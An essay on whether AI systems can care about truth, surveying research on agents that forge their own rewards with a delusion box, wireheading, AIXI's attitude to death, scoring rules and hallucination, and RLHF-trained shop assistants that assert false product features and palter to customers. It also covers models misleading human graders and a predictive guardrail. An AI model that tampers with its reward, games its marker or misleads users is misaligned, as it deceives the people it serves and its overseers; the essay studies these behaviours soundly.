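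Suppose the agent has eight equally likely hypotheses about its surroundings, all of which include the box, and each real observation rules out half of those that remain. After three observations, it has one hypothesis left. If it programs the box to output zeros instead, all eight hypotheses predict zeros, so after three observations it still has all eight. The agent might run the box a few times to learn how it works, but after that it learns nothing from forged observations.

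The knowledge-seeker has this protection because it can't surprise itself with something it has planned, not because it ignores observations. Its score depends on them as much as the other agents' scores do. If designers instead measured how much a reward-maximising agent had learned and sent it the result as its reward, the agent could use the box to forge that number.

Of the four agents, the knowledge-seeker comes closest to caring about truth, because it seeks knowledge for its own sake. But it values any observation that rules out possibilities, whereas a historian wants to know who started a war and doesn't care how many raindrops fell on the battlefield.

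This causes trouble when some events are random. Any particular sequence of 20 fair coin tosses has less than one chance in a million of occurring, so seeing it rules out a huge number of other sequences. But someone who already knew that the coin was fair learns nothing about how it works. A close relative of Ring and Orseau's agent seeks out unpredictable observations, and according to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), noise distracts it from telling possible environments apart.

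Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) dealt with this in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* by having the agent maximise information gain instead. *AIXIjs* (2017) defines this as the amount by which an observation reduces the entropy, a measure of uncertainty, of the agent's beliefs. In the example with eight hypotheses, the first observation reduces the uncertainty from 3 bits to 2, a gain of 1 bit. Another toss of a coin the agent knows is fair gains it 0 bits. Orseau and colleagues show that their agent doesn't treat noise as information, and that it learns to predict even the results of actions it doesn't take.

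### Agents that can die

So far nothing can harm the agents, and Ring and Orseau write that they "have nothing to lose by using the delusion box". Someone who thinks that caring requires having something to lose might suspect that this is why three of the four agents deceive themselves.

Ring and Orseau next place the agent's code inside the environment, where events can alter or delete it. An imaginary, infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs the code. The agent now has bodily vulnerability because a mistake can destroy it. They also introduce a survival agent, which gets 1 point for each step at which its code is still the original.

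The reward-seeker uses the box even when its code is in danger. In the case Ring and Orseau analyse, the agent's code can only be the original or a "simpleton" that always acts in the same way and makes the box report a reward of 0. While the original code runs, the agent can make the box report 1. It therefore gets 1 when its code is intact and 0 when it isn't, just like the survival agent. Since both agents maximise the same quantity, they behave in the same way.

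The reward-seeker now has a reason to study the world, but only to find threats to its code, like the hare that needs to know where the fox is. It can keep forging its reward while it watches for danger, because the box can let other information through.

The prediction-seeker's two aims conflict because it has to look at the world to avoid danger, but every look may lead to a wrong prediction. Ring and Orseau suspect that it will still find the box appealing. The goal-seeker might pursue its real goal, or it might first make itself safe enough to use the box, for instance by hiding from threats or eliminating them.

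Vulnerability can also make an agent learn less. Suppose that pressing a red button deletes the survival agent's code for one step, after which the environment restores it. After enough bad experiences, the agent never presses the button again. If the button later becomes harmless and opens the door to a library, the agent won't find out. Ring and Orseau point out that it may miss information that would have helped it survive.

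The knowledge-seeker still has no reason to use the box, but it has to protect its code to keep choosing intelligently. Ring and Orseau say that the threat of death makes it "somewhat more timorous". It might, for example, avoid a volcano it would otherwise have explored. But it doesn't become a survival agent, because it seeks knowledge, and it could stay safe in an empty room forever without learning anything.

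In these models, bodily vulnerability is neither necessary nor sufficient for seeking truth. The knowledge-seeker seeks truth even when nothing can harm it, and the mortal reward-seeker still forges its reward. Someone who thinks caring requires the possibility of loss can accept both points, since even an immortal knowledge-seeker does worse by its own measure when it learns nothing. Someone who also thinks loss requires feeling will say that none of these agents cares about anything.

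The reasoning is also less secure than it may look from the formulas. Ring and Orseau offer "statements" and "arguments" because they could not fully prove everything. Their argument that the reward-seeker acts like a survival agent covers only the case with the simpleton, and only an agent that already knows how its environment works. They expect a learning agent to eventually behave similarly. Their argument about the knowledge-seeker and the box is also about a version that knows its environment. A real system, which can't do AIXI's calculations, might never discover that it could tamper with its inputs, or might not want to.

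### What death is worth to an agent

Ring and Orseau treat death as damage to an agent's code. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) found another possible definition in the mathematics of AIXI. The probabilities AIXI gives to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1. If they add up to 0.9, Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.1 as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying at that step, since a dead agent observes nothing.

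They prove that the agent then values death exactly as it would value an endless existence with a reward of 0. Suppose it expects ten more steps with a reward of 0.6 each, and that later rewards count as much as earlier ones. Living is worth 6 and death is worth 0, so it avoids death. If its designers subtract 1 from every reward, living is worth −4 and death is still worth 0, so the agent seeks death.

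Adding 100 to both of the quiz program's scores changed nothing, because the two scores moved together. Here the value of death stays at 0 while everything else moves. For an agent that knows its environment, Martin and colleagues prove that it avoids certain, immediate death if rewards are never negative, and chooses it whenever it can if rewards are always negative. (They set aside situations in which every option is worth 0.)

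Self-preservation is therefore poor evidence that anything matters to such an agent. Its designers can turn a strong preference for survival into a strong preference for death by shifting the reward range from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0, without changing anything the agent knows about the world. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using this for safety, by building agents that would destroy themselves if they became capable enough to do so.

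Danger can even lead the agent to a false belief. Suppose it starts out thinking it is equally likely to be in a safe world or in one where it has a 10% chance of dying at every step. It is in the dangerous world but survives 20 steps. The chance of surviving that long is about 12% in the dangerous world and 100% in the safe one, so the agent now puts the probability that it is in the dangerous world at about 11%.

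Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of dying, given the actions it actually takes, eventually falls to zero even if the risk is real. The longer it survives, the safer it thinks it is, and only its death could correct this. It can still believe that jumping off a cliff would kill it, as long as it has never jumped. But near misses it survives without noticing make it overconfident.

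Wyeth and Hutter (2025) question the link with death in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They point out that the missing probability arises because some of the programs AIXI considers stop making predictions, and they know of no strong argument that this tends to match a real chance of dying. They propose treating the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next, and study a rule that assumes the worst continuation consistent with that ignorance. Under this rule, subtracting 1 from every reward would not reverse the agent's choices, because the worst continuation would become worse by the same amount. They acknowledge that ignorance alone doesn't justify such pessimism.

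Even an agent that understands the danger accurately has to choose between learning and safety. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) considers agents that explore enough to eventually act optimally in any computable environment. It proves that such an agent is certain to end up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it can no longer do anything that would destroy it. The proof assumes that no course of action in the agent's true environment brings nearly perfect rewards forever.

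Their remedy is an agent that lets a mentor explore for it, which keeps it out of danger while it learns. The more it expects to learn from exploring, the more likely it is to hand control to the mentor. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor and rarely needs help.

### Wanting something about the world

The knowledge-seeking agent avoids the box because it would learn nothing from forged observations. An agent with a more practical aim can also avoid the box if that aim is about the world itself rather than the agent's observations.

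Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, explains the idea with his dogs. They are out of sight, but he believes they are in the kitchen and, since he can't hear them, thinks they are resting. He wants them to be happy, and he judges that they are by using his mental model of the house, not anything he can currently see. A film about happy dogs wouldn't satisfy him, because he knows films are make-believe.

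Hibbard proposes that an artificial agent should work the same way. It would build a model of the world from its actions and observations, then use the model to calculate how well things are going. If such an agent programmed the box to show well-fed dogs, its model would include the box and that programming, so the agent would still conclude that the dogs were hungry.

The designers have to describe what they want before the agent has built its model, and hope the description matches something in that model. Hibbard says this will not work in every possible environment, though he expects it to work for agents that people build to act in the physical world. He supports the proposal with two examples but no general proof. In an appendix to a later paper, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter add that some aims directly favour self-delusion. For instance, an agent that wanted its sensor to read 1 would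 be aiming at a fact about the world, but it could achieve that aim by tampering with the sensor.

An agent that refuses the box doesn't necessarily care about truth, either. Hibbard's agent wants to know whether the dogs have eaten so that it can feed them if they haven't. It doesn't care how old the kitchen is unless that affects the dogs. By premise 6, this agent doesn't care about truth, because it wants the truth only as a means. But its interest in the truth is more robust than the reward-seeker's, since it can't get what it wants by deceiving itself.

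*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proposes an agent that treats reward as *evidence* about what it should want, to try to spare designers from having to describe its goal in advance. "Wireheading" means tampering with one's own reward, and is named after experiments in which rats neglected food to stimulate their brains' pleasure centres. The paper compares the choice of whether to wirehead to Nozick's experience machine, which offers a lifetime of pleasant delusions. A reward-seeker would enter the machine, but an agent that wanted something about the world would not.

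Telling an agent to learn its goal from rewards isn't enough, because it may then forge the evidence. In one example, a chess-playing agent can end up in a neutral position, worth 0, or a lost one. It thinks there is a 2/3 chance that losing is bad (worth −1) and a 1/3 chance that losing is good (worth 1). If it loses on purpose and sets its reward sensor to read 1, it concludes that losing is good and that it has done as well as possible, because a lost position can give a reward of 1 only if losing is good.

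Everitt and Hutter prevent this by letting the agent take an action only if the rewards it expects to see afterwards have the probabilities that its current beliefs about its goal imply. Those beliefs imply that a lost position brings −1 with a probability of 2/3 and 1 with a probability of 1/3. If the agent altered the sensor, it would see 1 for certain, so the restriction rules out altering it. With a working sensor, the expected reward for losing is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, which is worse than 0, so the agent tries not to lose.

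The restriction still allows the agent to learn. Everitt and Hutter compare it to looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't change anyone's estimate of whether there is milk, but seeing the milk should. Someone who taped a picture of milk over their eyes before opening the door would violate the restriction, because they would know in advance what they were going to see.

They prove that the restricted agent has no incentive to falsify its reward. They also ran a small simulation in which agents chose among 20 states, some with faulty reward sensors. An ordinary reward-seeking agent always chose a state whose sensor reported the maximum reward regardless of the facts. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only states with working sensors.

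The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. Extending it to a longer series of actions was still an open problem. The designers also have to give the agent beliefs about its goal that agree with its predictions of reward whenever its sensors work properly, and Everitt and Hutter had only partial suggestions for how to do this. The agent could still damage its sensors by accident, or someone else could tamper with them.

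Still, their agent is a counterexample to the idea that learning from reward must mean aiming at it. The agent uses reward to work out what goal to pursue. If its designers' rewards showed that they valued discovering the truth for its own sake, it could in principle come to pursue discovery as its final goal.

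## How far a reward for accuracy can stand in for care about truth

Everitt and Hutter's agent has to infer from its rewards what its designers value. Designers who value accuracy could be more direct and make the reward depend on accuracy. A system that aimed only at such a reward would value truth as a means, as stated in premise 5. It might still tell people the truth nearly all the time, depending on how the designers graded its answers.

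### What a wrong answer costs

Suppose an exam gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A student who thinks there is a 10% chance that a treaty dates from 1648 expects 0.1 points from writing "1648" and nothing from admitting she doesn't know. A wrong guess scores the same as "I don't know", so a student who wants only points should always guess.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that marking of this kind helps explain why language models still state falsehoods with confidence, an error known as hallucination. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined marked answers as simply right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers try to do well on these tests, and a model that guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know".

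Kalai and colleagues trace many of these errors to the models' initial training on text, not to the marking. They prove that this training would produce errors even if every sentence in the text were true. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, for example, they expect a model at this stage to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, because no pattern links a person's name to a date.

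They propose taking points off for wrong answers. Let t be the confidence that designers want a system to have before it answers. A wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, a right answer still earns 1, and "I don't know" still earns 0. If the system's confidence is p, its expected score from answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above 0 only when p is greater than t.

If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A system that is 60% confident has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 if it answers, so it does better to say "I don't know", which scores 0. A system that is 80% confident has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer. Compared with the old marking, the penalty changes what the less confident system says but not its belief.

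Kalai and colleagues remark that people learn to admit uncertainty outside school, from hard knocks, whereas language models are always taking a test. Models don't need to be capable of being harmed to have an incentive to admit uncertainty, because a penalty for wrong answers is only a number in their score. It gives the same incentive to any system that maximises its score, including one that can't be harmed.

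In a follow-up paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) put 4,326 factual questions to four leading models of 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They tried a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and says "I don't know" if it judges the two answers inconsistent. With GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from about 44% to 14% but also cut right answers from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would leave it out. When the researchers told the models how much credit they would get for saying "I don't know", and scored them accordingly, a version of the safeguard improved every model's score.

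The models answered "I don't know" more often when the penalty for errors was larger, but not often enough. When the penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have beaten them. A system that maximised its score and correctly judged how likely it was to be right would not do so badly. These models either overestimated how likely they were to be right or did not fully adjust their answers to the stated scoring.

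Someone also has to choose t, the confidence required before answering, and wanting to get things right doesn't determine what it should be. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less damage than inventing the capacity of a lift. Two doctors who care equally about the truth may disagree about how sure they should be before diagnosing a disease. Declining to answer doesn't show care about truth either, since a student may leave a question blank only because guessing would lower their expected score.

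### Scores that favour stating one's real confidence

A penalty for errors shows only whether a system's confidence is above or below the chosen threshold. Designers can also ask for the confidence itself and score it with a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability she believes. The best known is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains.

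Suppose a forecaster is 70% confident that a bill will pass tomorrow. If she says 0.7, her penalty is 0.3² = 0.09 if it passes and 0.7² = 0.49 if it fails, so her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she claims to be certain that it will pass, her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30. Any exaggeration raises her expected penalty, because saying q when she believes p adds (q − p)² to it.

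Squaring the difference is essential. If the penalty were just the size of the difference, her expected penalty would be 0.42 for saying 0.7 and 0.30 for claiming certainty. A score that seems to reward closeness to the truth can therefore still reward exaggeration.

The Brier score also gives her a reason to find things out. If phoning three undecided members would tell her how the vote will go, the calls would cut her expected penalty from 0.21 to 0. As long as someone else chooses the questions and marks them fairly, a forecaster who cares only about her score has reason to do much of what a forecaster who wants to know would do. (The prediction-seeking agent could, in effect, choose its own.)

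One of these forecasters still wants the truth as an end and the other only as a means, which is the contrast in premise 6. As with the two students who solved the cancer problem, we couldn't tell them apart by their results. But if nobody were going to score the question about the bill, only the forecaster who wants to know the answer would have a reason to phone the three members.

### Training a model to state its confidence

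In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) added the Brier score to the reward used in reinforcement learning. Their model answers a question and then states its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence.

Damani and colleagues prove that a model maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's true probability of being right. A model could avoid the penalty entirely by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0, but its reward would then be 0. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states p as its confidence, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². An answer with a 50% chance of being right therefore earns 0.25 on average, and a likelier one earns more.

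They also point out that some proper scoring rules do reward the trick, such as the logarithmic rule, whose penalty grows without limit as a forecaster becomes surer of something false. Under this rule, an honest 50% answer earns about 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, so the deliberately wrong answer would score better.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two passages. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both passages, so the model often lacked the facts it needed. They then measured calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the things she calls 70% likely turn out to be true. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers, so 0 is perfect.

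| Model | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Six other tests: accuracy | Six other tests: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Rewarded for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same model, with a separate program judging its confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Rewarded for right answers and for stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

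The model rewarded only for correct answers got 63% of the questions right, with a calibration error of 0.37. Its training did not score its confidence, and its calibration error would have been the same if it had claimed to be certain every time. Adding the Brier penalty nearly eliminated the calibration error and barely reduced accuracy. In a separate experiment with mathematics problems, the penalty cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10.

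The improvement carried over only partly to other kinds of question, where the gap still averaged 21 percentage points. We can't infer what the model wants from this alone, since a careful historian may also misjudge how much she knows about chemistry.

The result is harder to read as the beginning of care about truth because the separate program in the third row achieved nearly the same calibration by judging the ordinary model's answers, without changing that model. Damani and colleagues' model writes out an analysis of its uncertainty before it states a number, which looks more like self-examination. But the reward depended only on the answer and the number, so it would have strengthened any kind of analysis that led to good answers and numbers.

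### Learning from what happens

In these experiments the right answers came from an answer key. Other researchers ask models to forecast real events and score the forecasts against what happens. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, a 2025 paper, describes training a model with 14 billion parameters this way, using the Brier score. The researchers also had to set a penalty for failing to give a forecast. In one version of the training it was the full penalty of 1, and in another it was 0.25, the same as for a forecast of 50%.

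According to a survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), one model of this size matched the reported accuracy of larger leading models and was better calibrated. The survey says this suggests but does not prove that a well-designed reward can partly make up for a smaller model. Another project used tens of thousands of forecasting questions generated from the news, but nobody has yet tested its model with real money or in a tournament against experts.

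According to the survey, rewarding a model for a single outcome can also teach it to rationalise that outcome. Suppose a team with a 10% chance of winning wins. A forecaster who said 90% for bad reasons gets a penalty of 0.01, while one who said 10% for good reasons gets 0.81. Over many such matches, the first forecaster's penalty would average 0.73 and the second's 0.09. But training on this match alone would strengthen the bad reasoning.

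General progress in language models doesn't necessarily make their probabilities more accurate. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and showed the models only the question. On events after their training data ended, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, where lower is better. They beat a simple forecaster that relied on how often such questions resolve to "yes", but only by 0.024 to 0.033, and newer or higher-tier versions did not do significantly better. Models that could search for evidence might do better.

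### When the score and the truth separate

All these scores depend on a marker, which can be wrong. Damani and colleagues marked HotpotQA answers by checking whether they matched the key exactly. If the key is "Mark Twain", this method marks "Samuel Clemens" wrong. A proper scoring rule then rewards the model for stating how likely its answer is to match the key, which may differ from how likely the answer is to be true. Four of the ten tests that Kalai and colleagues examined used language models as markers, which may occasionally mark a wrong bluff as correct. Human markers can make the same mistake, so training on human approval can reward misleading answers too.

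If a system could predict its marker's mistakes, it would maximise its score by repeating them with full confidence. A student who cares about truth might also give a wrong answer to pass an exam with a faulty key. But she would have a reason to report the fault, even if correcting it lowered her mark.

Even when the marker is right, the score can also reward something other than finding out the truth. The forecaster who is 70% sure that the bill will pass can cut her expected penalty to 0 by asking the three undecided members how they will vote, but bribing them would work just as well. If she bribed them, her forecast would be honest and accurate, but she would have changed the facts to fit it instead of finding them out.

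In 2013, the philosopher Hilary Greaves described a case in which having a belief changes the facts. Bob is about to leap across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his confidence that he will succeed. Whatever probability he believes is therefore correct. But if his confidence is p, his expected Brier penalty is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 if he is 50% confident and 0 if he is certain either way. By this measure, being certain that he will fall is as good as being certain that he will make it. If Bob believed whatever a score-maximising adviser told him, the adviser would have no reason to prefer the forecast that saved his life.

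Designers could reduce this problem by scoring only forecasts that nobody reads before the event. Such a forecast couldn't make itself come true, though a system able to act in other ways could still interfere with the event.

### One false belief for ten true ones

Greaves also described a case in which one false belief would let someone hold several accurate ones. Emily is walking in a garden and can plainly see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and they can read her mind. If she is certain that there is no child in front of her, all ten will come out. If she is certain that there is one, each of the ten has a 50% chance of coming out. In general, each comes out with probability 1 − x/2, where x is her degree of belief that there is a child in front of her.

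If Emily believes that there is a child in front of her, which she can plainly see, she incurs no penalty for that belief. For each of the other ten children, her best option is to be 50% confident that the child will come out, with an expected penalty of 0.25, so her expected total is 2.5. If she denies that there is a child in front of her, she incurs the full penalty of 1. But she can then be certain that the other ten will come out, and she will be right, so her total is only 1. Emily would therefore have to deny what she can see to minimise her total penalty.

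Most people find this irrational, and Greaves argued that theories which judge beliefs by the accuracy they produce have trouble explaining why. *Counterfactualism Handout*, which defends a view that faces a similar objection, calls such trades "epistemic bribes".

Someone who cares about truth would have little reason to accept Emily's bribe. If Emily believes her eyes, she already knows how the other children decide and the chance that each will come out. Denying that the first child is there would make the others easier to predict, but it wouldn't teach her anything new about how they decide. Like the bribed vote, it would improve her score by changing what there is to predict.

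A bribe that offered real discoveries would be harder to refuse. Suppose a physicist could take a pill that would make her believe, wrongly, that her grandmother was born in Lisbon, and in return she would learn the answers to ten problems she has worked on all her life. She might accept *because* she cares about truth. Wanting to get things right for its own sake doesn't determine how she should weigh one error against ten discoveries.

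She would need the pill, though, because she couldn't reach the belief by reflecting on how useful it would be. Its usefulness is no evidence of where her grandmother was born. Some philosophers answer Greaves similarly, holding that we should choose actions for their results but judge beliefs by how well they fit the world. On this view, love of truth might justify taking the pill but could never justify looking at a child and concluding that no child is there.

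Training on a total score doesn't reflect this distinction. If a false answer early in a long task made later questions easier, reinforcement learning could strengthen the tendency to give it. This can't happen in experiments like that of Damani and colleagues, where each question has its own score and the answer to one doesn't affect the next.

### A predictor without goals

Many of these problems arise because a system pursues its score. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose building a system that has no goals of its own and does not act in the world. Their "Scientist AI" would form theories to explain what it observes and use them to answer questions with probabilities. Researchers could use it to speed up their work. It could also serve as a guardrail on other AI systems by estimating, before they act,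 the probability that an action would cause harm. The action would be blocked if the estimate was high.

If it worked as intended, a Scientist AI would not care about truth in the sense used here, because caring about truth is a kind of wanting and this system would want nothing. It could still be highly accurate. Tide tables already show that accuracy doesn't require caring, but each covers one narrow kind of question that someone has worked out in advance. A Scientist AI would also be accurate on questions that nobody had prepared it for. Even if both arguments against caring machines are sound, people would still have good reason to rely on its answers.

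Smith might object that something has to make a thinker look for the mistake when a coffee cup seems to leap. A Scientist AI could partly meet this need by calculating probabilities, because an observational error is far more likely than a leaping cup. But it wouldn't go and check the cup, so if the existing evidence didn't settle the question, somebody would have to want the answer enough to gather more. A person who cares about truth may also tell a colleague that she is asking the wrong question, whereas a Scientist AI would estimate the probability of that only if she asked.

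The proposal doesn't yet show that anyone can build such a system with broad abilities and no goals. Training can produce a goal that nobody intended, as it did in the coin game, and a predictor might acquire one too. If its forecasts could affect the events used to score them, training might favour forecasts that made those events easier to predict, as Bob's certainty does. The system could then start to steer the world towards predictable outcomes, even though its designers had asked it only for probabilities.

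## What tests of language models show about indifference to truth

A Scientist AI would give probabilities without presenting itself as a speaker with its own views. Chatbots talk much more like people, and some philosophers think this is misleading because chatbots produce bullshit, in Harry Frankfurt's technical sense.

In a 1986 essay, Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech produced without concern for whether it is true. A liar has to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it, but a bullshitter ignores it. For example, a student who hasn't read a novel might tell her seminar that it is about memory. She may be right, but she doesn't care whether she is. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes Frankfurt as saying that a bullshitter necessarily tries to deceive us about "his enterprise". The student wants the class to think she is describing the novel, when she is only trying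 to sound well read.

The blog post takes its title from a 2024 paper in which the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue that ChatGPT fits the definition. They reason that if ChatGPT has no intentions, it doesn't intend to say anything true. If it does have intentions, its design suggests that it intends to produce text like a person's, and true sentences serve that purpose only as far as they sound right. They conclude that it is indifferent to truth either way, and call its output at least "soft" bullshit. "Hard" bullshit also requires an intention to mislead people about the speaker's aims, and they are less sure that ChatGPT has that intention.

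But indifference seems to require someone who could have cared. The student could have cared about the novel, whereas a stone couldn't, and Hicks and his co-authors agree that it would be absurd to call a stone a bullshitter. They answer that ChatGPT, unlike a stone, produces what look like statements. A recorded train announcement does too, and nobody accuses it of bullshit. They could reply that engineers built the announcements to be accurate and ChatGPT to be convincing. But that makes the argument depend on what the engineers wanted, and developers now also train models on tasks with checkable answers.

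Landes (2025), in *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, puts the case against chatbots more bluntly, arguing that a language model only predicts likely next words, so "There's nothing there to do the caring." If he is right, there is also nothing there that could be indifferent, and "bullshit" describes the text and not the program. He also treats a model's initial training as a full account of what it does, a mistake Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy.

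### Measuring whether claims follow beliefs

Landes describes a friend who likes people to think he is an insomniac, and always says that he slept less than he did. If he says he slept three hours, someone who knows this habit can infer that he slept longer. But if he has no idea how long he slept and says "three hours" because it sounds low, nobody can infer anything about how long he slept. A bullshitter's statements, unlike a liar's, don't vary with what he believes, which suggests a way to test for indifference.

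Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) quantified this difference in *Machine Bullshit*. They treat a language model's internal representation of the facts as its "effective" belief, so they can measure indifference without settling whether the model has a mind. Their Bullshit Index is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between the probability a model gives to a statement and whether it asserts that statement. The index ignores the sign of r, which ranges from −1 to 1.

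Suppose a salesman has eight cameras. He thinks four of them each have a 90% chance of being waterproof, and the other four each have a 10% chance.

- If he calls the first four waterproof and says the others are not, r is 1 and the index is 0.
- If he says the reverse, r is −1 and the index is again 0, because he is lying consistently.
- If he calls the first four waterproof and also two of the others, r is about 0.58 and the index is 0.42.
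- If he calls two cameras from each group waterproof, his claims have nothing to do with his beliefs, so r is 0 and the index is 1.

The index doesn't measure whether a speaker cares about truth. The salesman may know which cameras leak and enjoy reading about lenses, yet tell customers whatever will sell a camera. Like the historian who lies to a rival about an archive, he could care about the truth without wanting to share it. The index is closer to a measure of honesty, except that it gives a consistent liar the same score as an honest speaker.

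### A shop assistant trained to please

Liang and colleagues tested two small language models as assistants in a simulated shop. A customer asks which of three products has some feature, such as a particular type of screen. The assistant's private information shows that the cheapest product has the feature, shows that it doesn't, or leaves the question open. Another language model classifies what the assistant claims. To estimate the assistant's belief, the researchers ask it a separate multiple-choice question and record the probability it gives to each answer.

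The researchers compared each model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback aimed at the customer's immediate satisfaction. The table gives the percentage of replies that claimed the product had the feature.

| Assistant's information | Llama-3-8b before | Llama-3-8b after | Llama-2-7b before | Llama-2-7b after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
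| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% | 18.8% | 70.9% |

The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285 on its scale of 0 to 1. The models' estimated beliefs did not get worse in the same way, so Liang and colleagues conclude that the training made the model "uncommitted to reporting" the truth rather than confused about it.

The trained models were not completely indifferent to the truth. Llama-3-8b still claimed the feature 30 percentage points more often when the product had it than when it didn't, down from 76 points before training. The training also made the assistants more likely to mislead customers with true statements, which Liang and colleagues call paltering. In one example, a financial adviser mentions a fund's strong past returns but leaves out its high risks. After training, each case of paltering harmed customers' choices nearly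 twice as much as before. A person who palters has to know the truth to decide which parts to leave out, so this behaviour looks more like deliberate deception than Frankfurt's bullshit. But a model could also produce it by learning that cheerful sentences score well.

Liang and colleagues also report an index of 0.95 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.99 for GPT-4o, which would mean almost total indifference. Both figures are unreliable. The researchers calculated them only from cases where the product had a known flaw. A model that recognised the flaw every time would have nearly constant beliefs, so a low correlation would be poor evidence about its honesty. The figures also don't match the correlations printed beside them, which would give index values of about 0.52 and 0.87 under the published formula.

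The shop experiment shows what training for immediate satisfaction can do to small models, but commercial developers also reward other things. As a remedy, the project page for *Machine Bullshit* suggests asking for feedback only after simulating what happens once the conversation ends. A customer who has learned that her new television lacks the screen she wanted will rate the assistant differently from one who is still looking forward to it.

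### Convincing people without being right

An earlier, widely cited experiment seemed to show that training models on human approval makes them better at convincing people that incorrect work is correct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They then gave people three minutes to judge each answer, or ten minutes to judge each program, and paid them more for correct judgments.

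After training, people approved the programs 14 percentage points more often and the answers 6 to 9 points more often, but the models were hardly more correct. The share of wrong programs that people accepted rose from 30% to 48%, and the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41–47% to 65–70%, depending on the reward. The question-answering model learned to give more consistent arguments for wrong answers and to invent more believable evidence. The programming model wrote tangled code that still passed the few simple tests people tried. When Wen and colleagues used correctness as the reward, the models became more correct, and their mistakes misled people far less often.

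Later work has cast doubt on these results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, reviewed the code and found major bugs that they say made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments and reran it, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead the people who give it. But an incentive doesn't show that a model has learned to act on it, and the 2024 figures are no longer good evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people.

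### Threats and tips

If a system cares about truth only when it has something at stake, raising the stakes might improve its answers. Users have tried this by threatening chatbots or offering them money, and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin has said that models tend to do better under threat. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues tested the idea on five models in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (2025), using 198 difficult science questions and 100 engineering questions.

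The researchers asked every model each question 25 times with each of eight added messages and 25 times without one. Some messages promised a tip of a thousand or a trillion dollars. Others threatened to punch the model, report it to HR or kick a puppy if it got the answer wrong. One was an email saying the model would have to be shut down and replaced unless it answered correctly in all 100 trials.

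The messages made no meaningful difference overall. Out of 40 comparisons between a model's usual score and its score with one of the messages, 5 were statistically significant for the science questions and 10 for the engineering questions, and some of these were declines. The email lowered some scores because the models replied to it instead of answering the question. The largest improvement, almost 10 percentage points, came when one model read a story about needing money for a mother's cancer treatment. Scores on single questions rose by up to 36 points or fell by up to 35, but with only 25 trials per question, chance could produce some changes of that size.

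This result is weak evidence about vulnerability because the threat to kick a puppy wasn't real. A threat in a prompt is more text for the model to respond to, and the model's parameters don't change whether it answers well or badly. The model may also treat the threat as a joke, as a student would if it were printed on an exam. The experiment also can't show whether a model minds being shut down.

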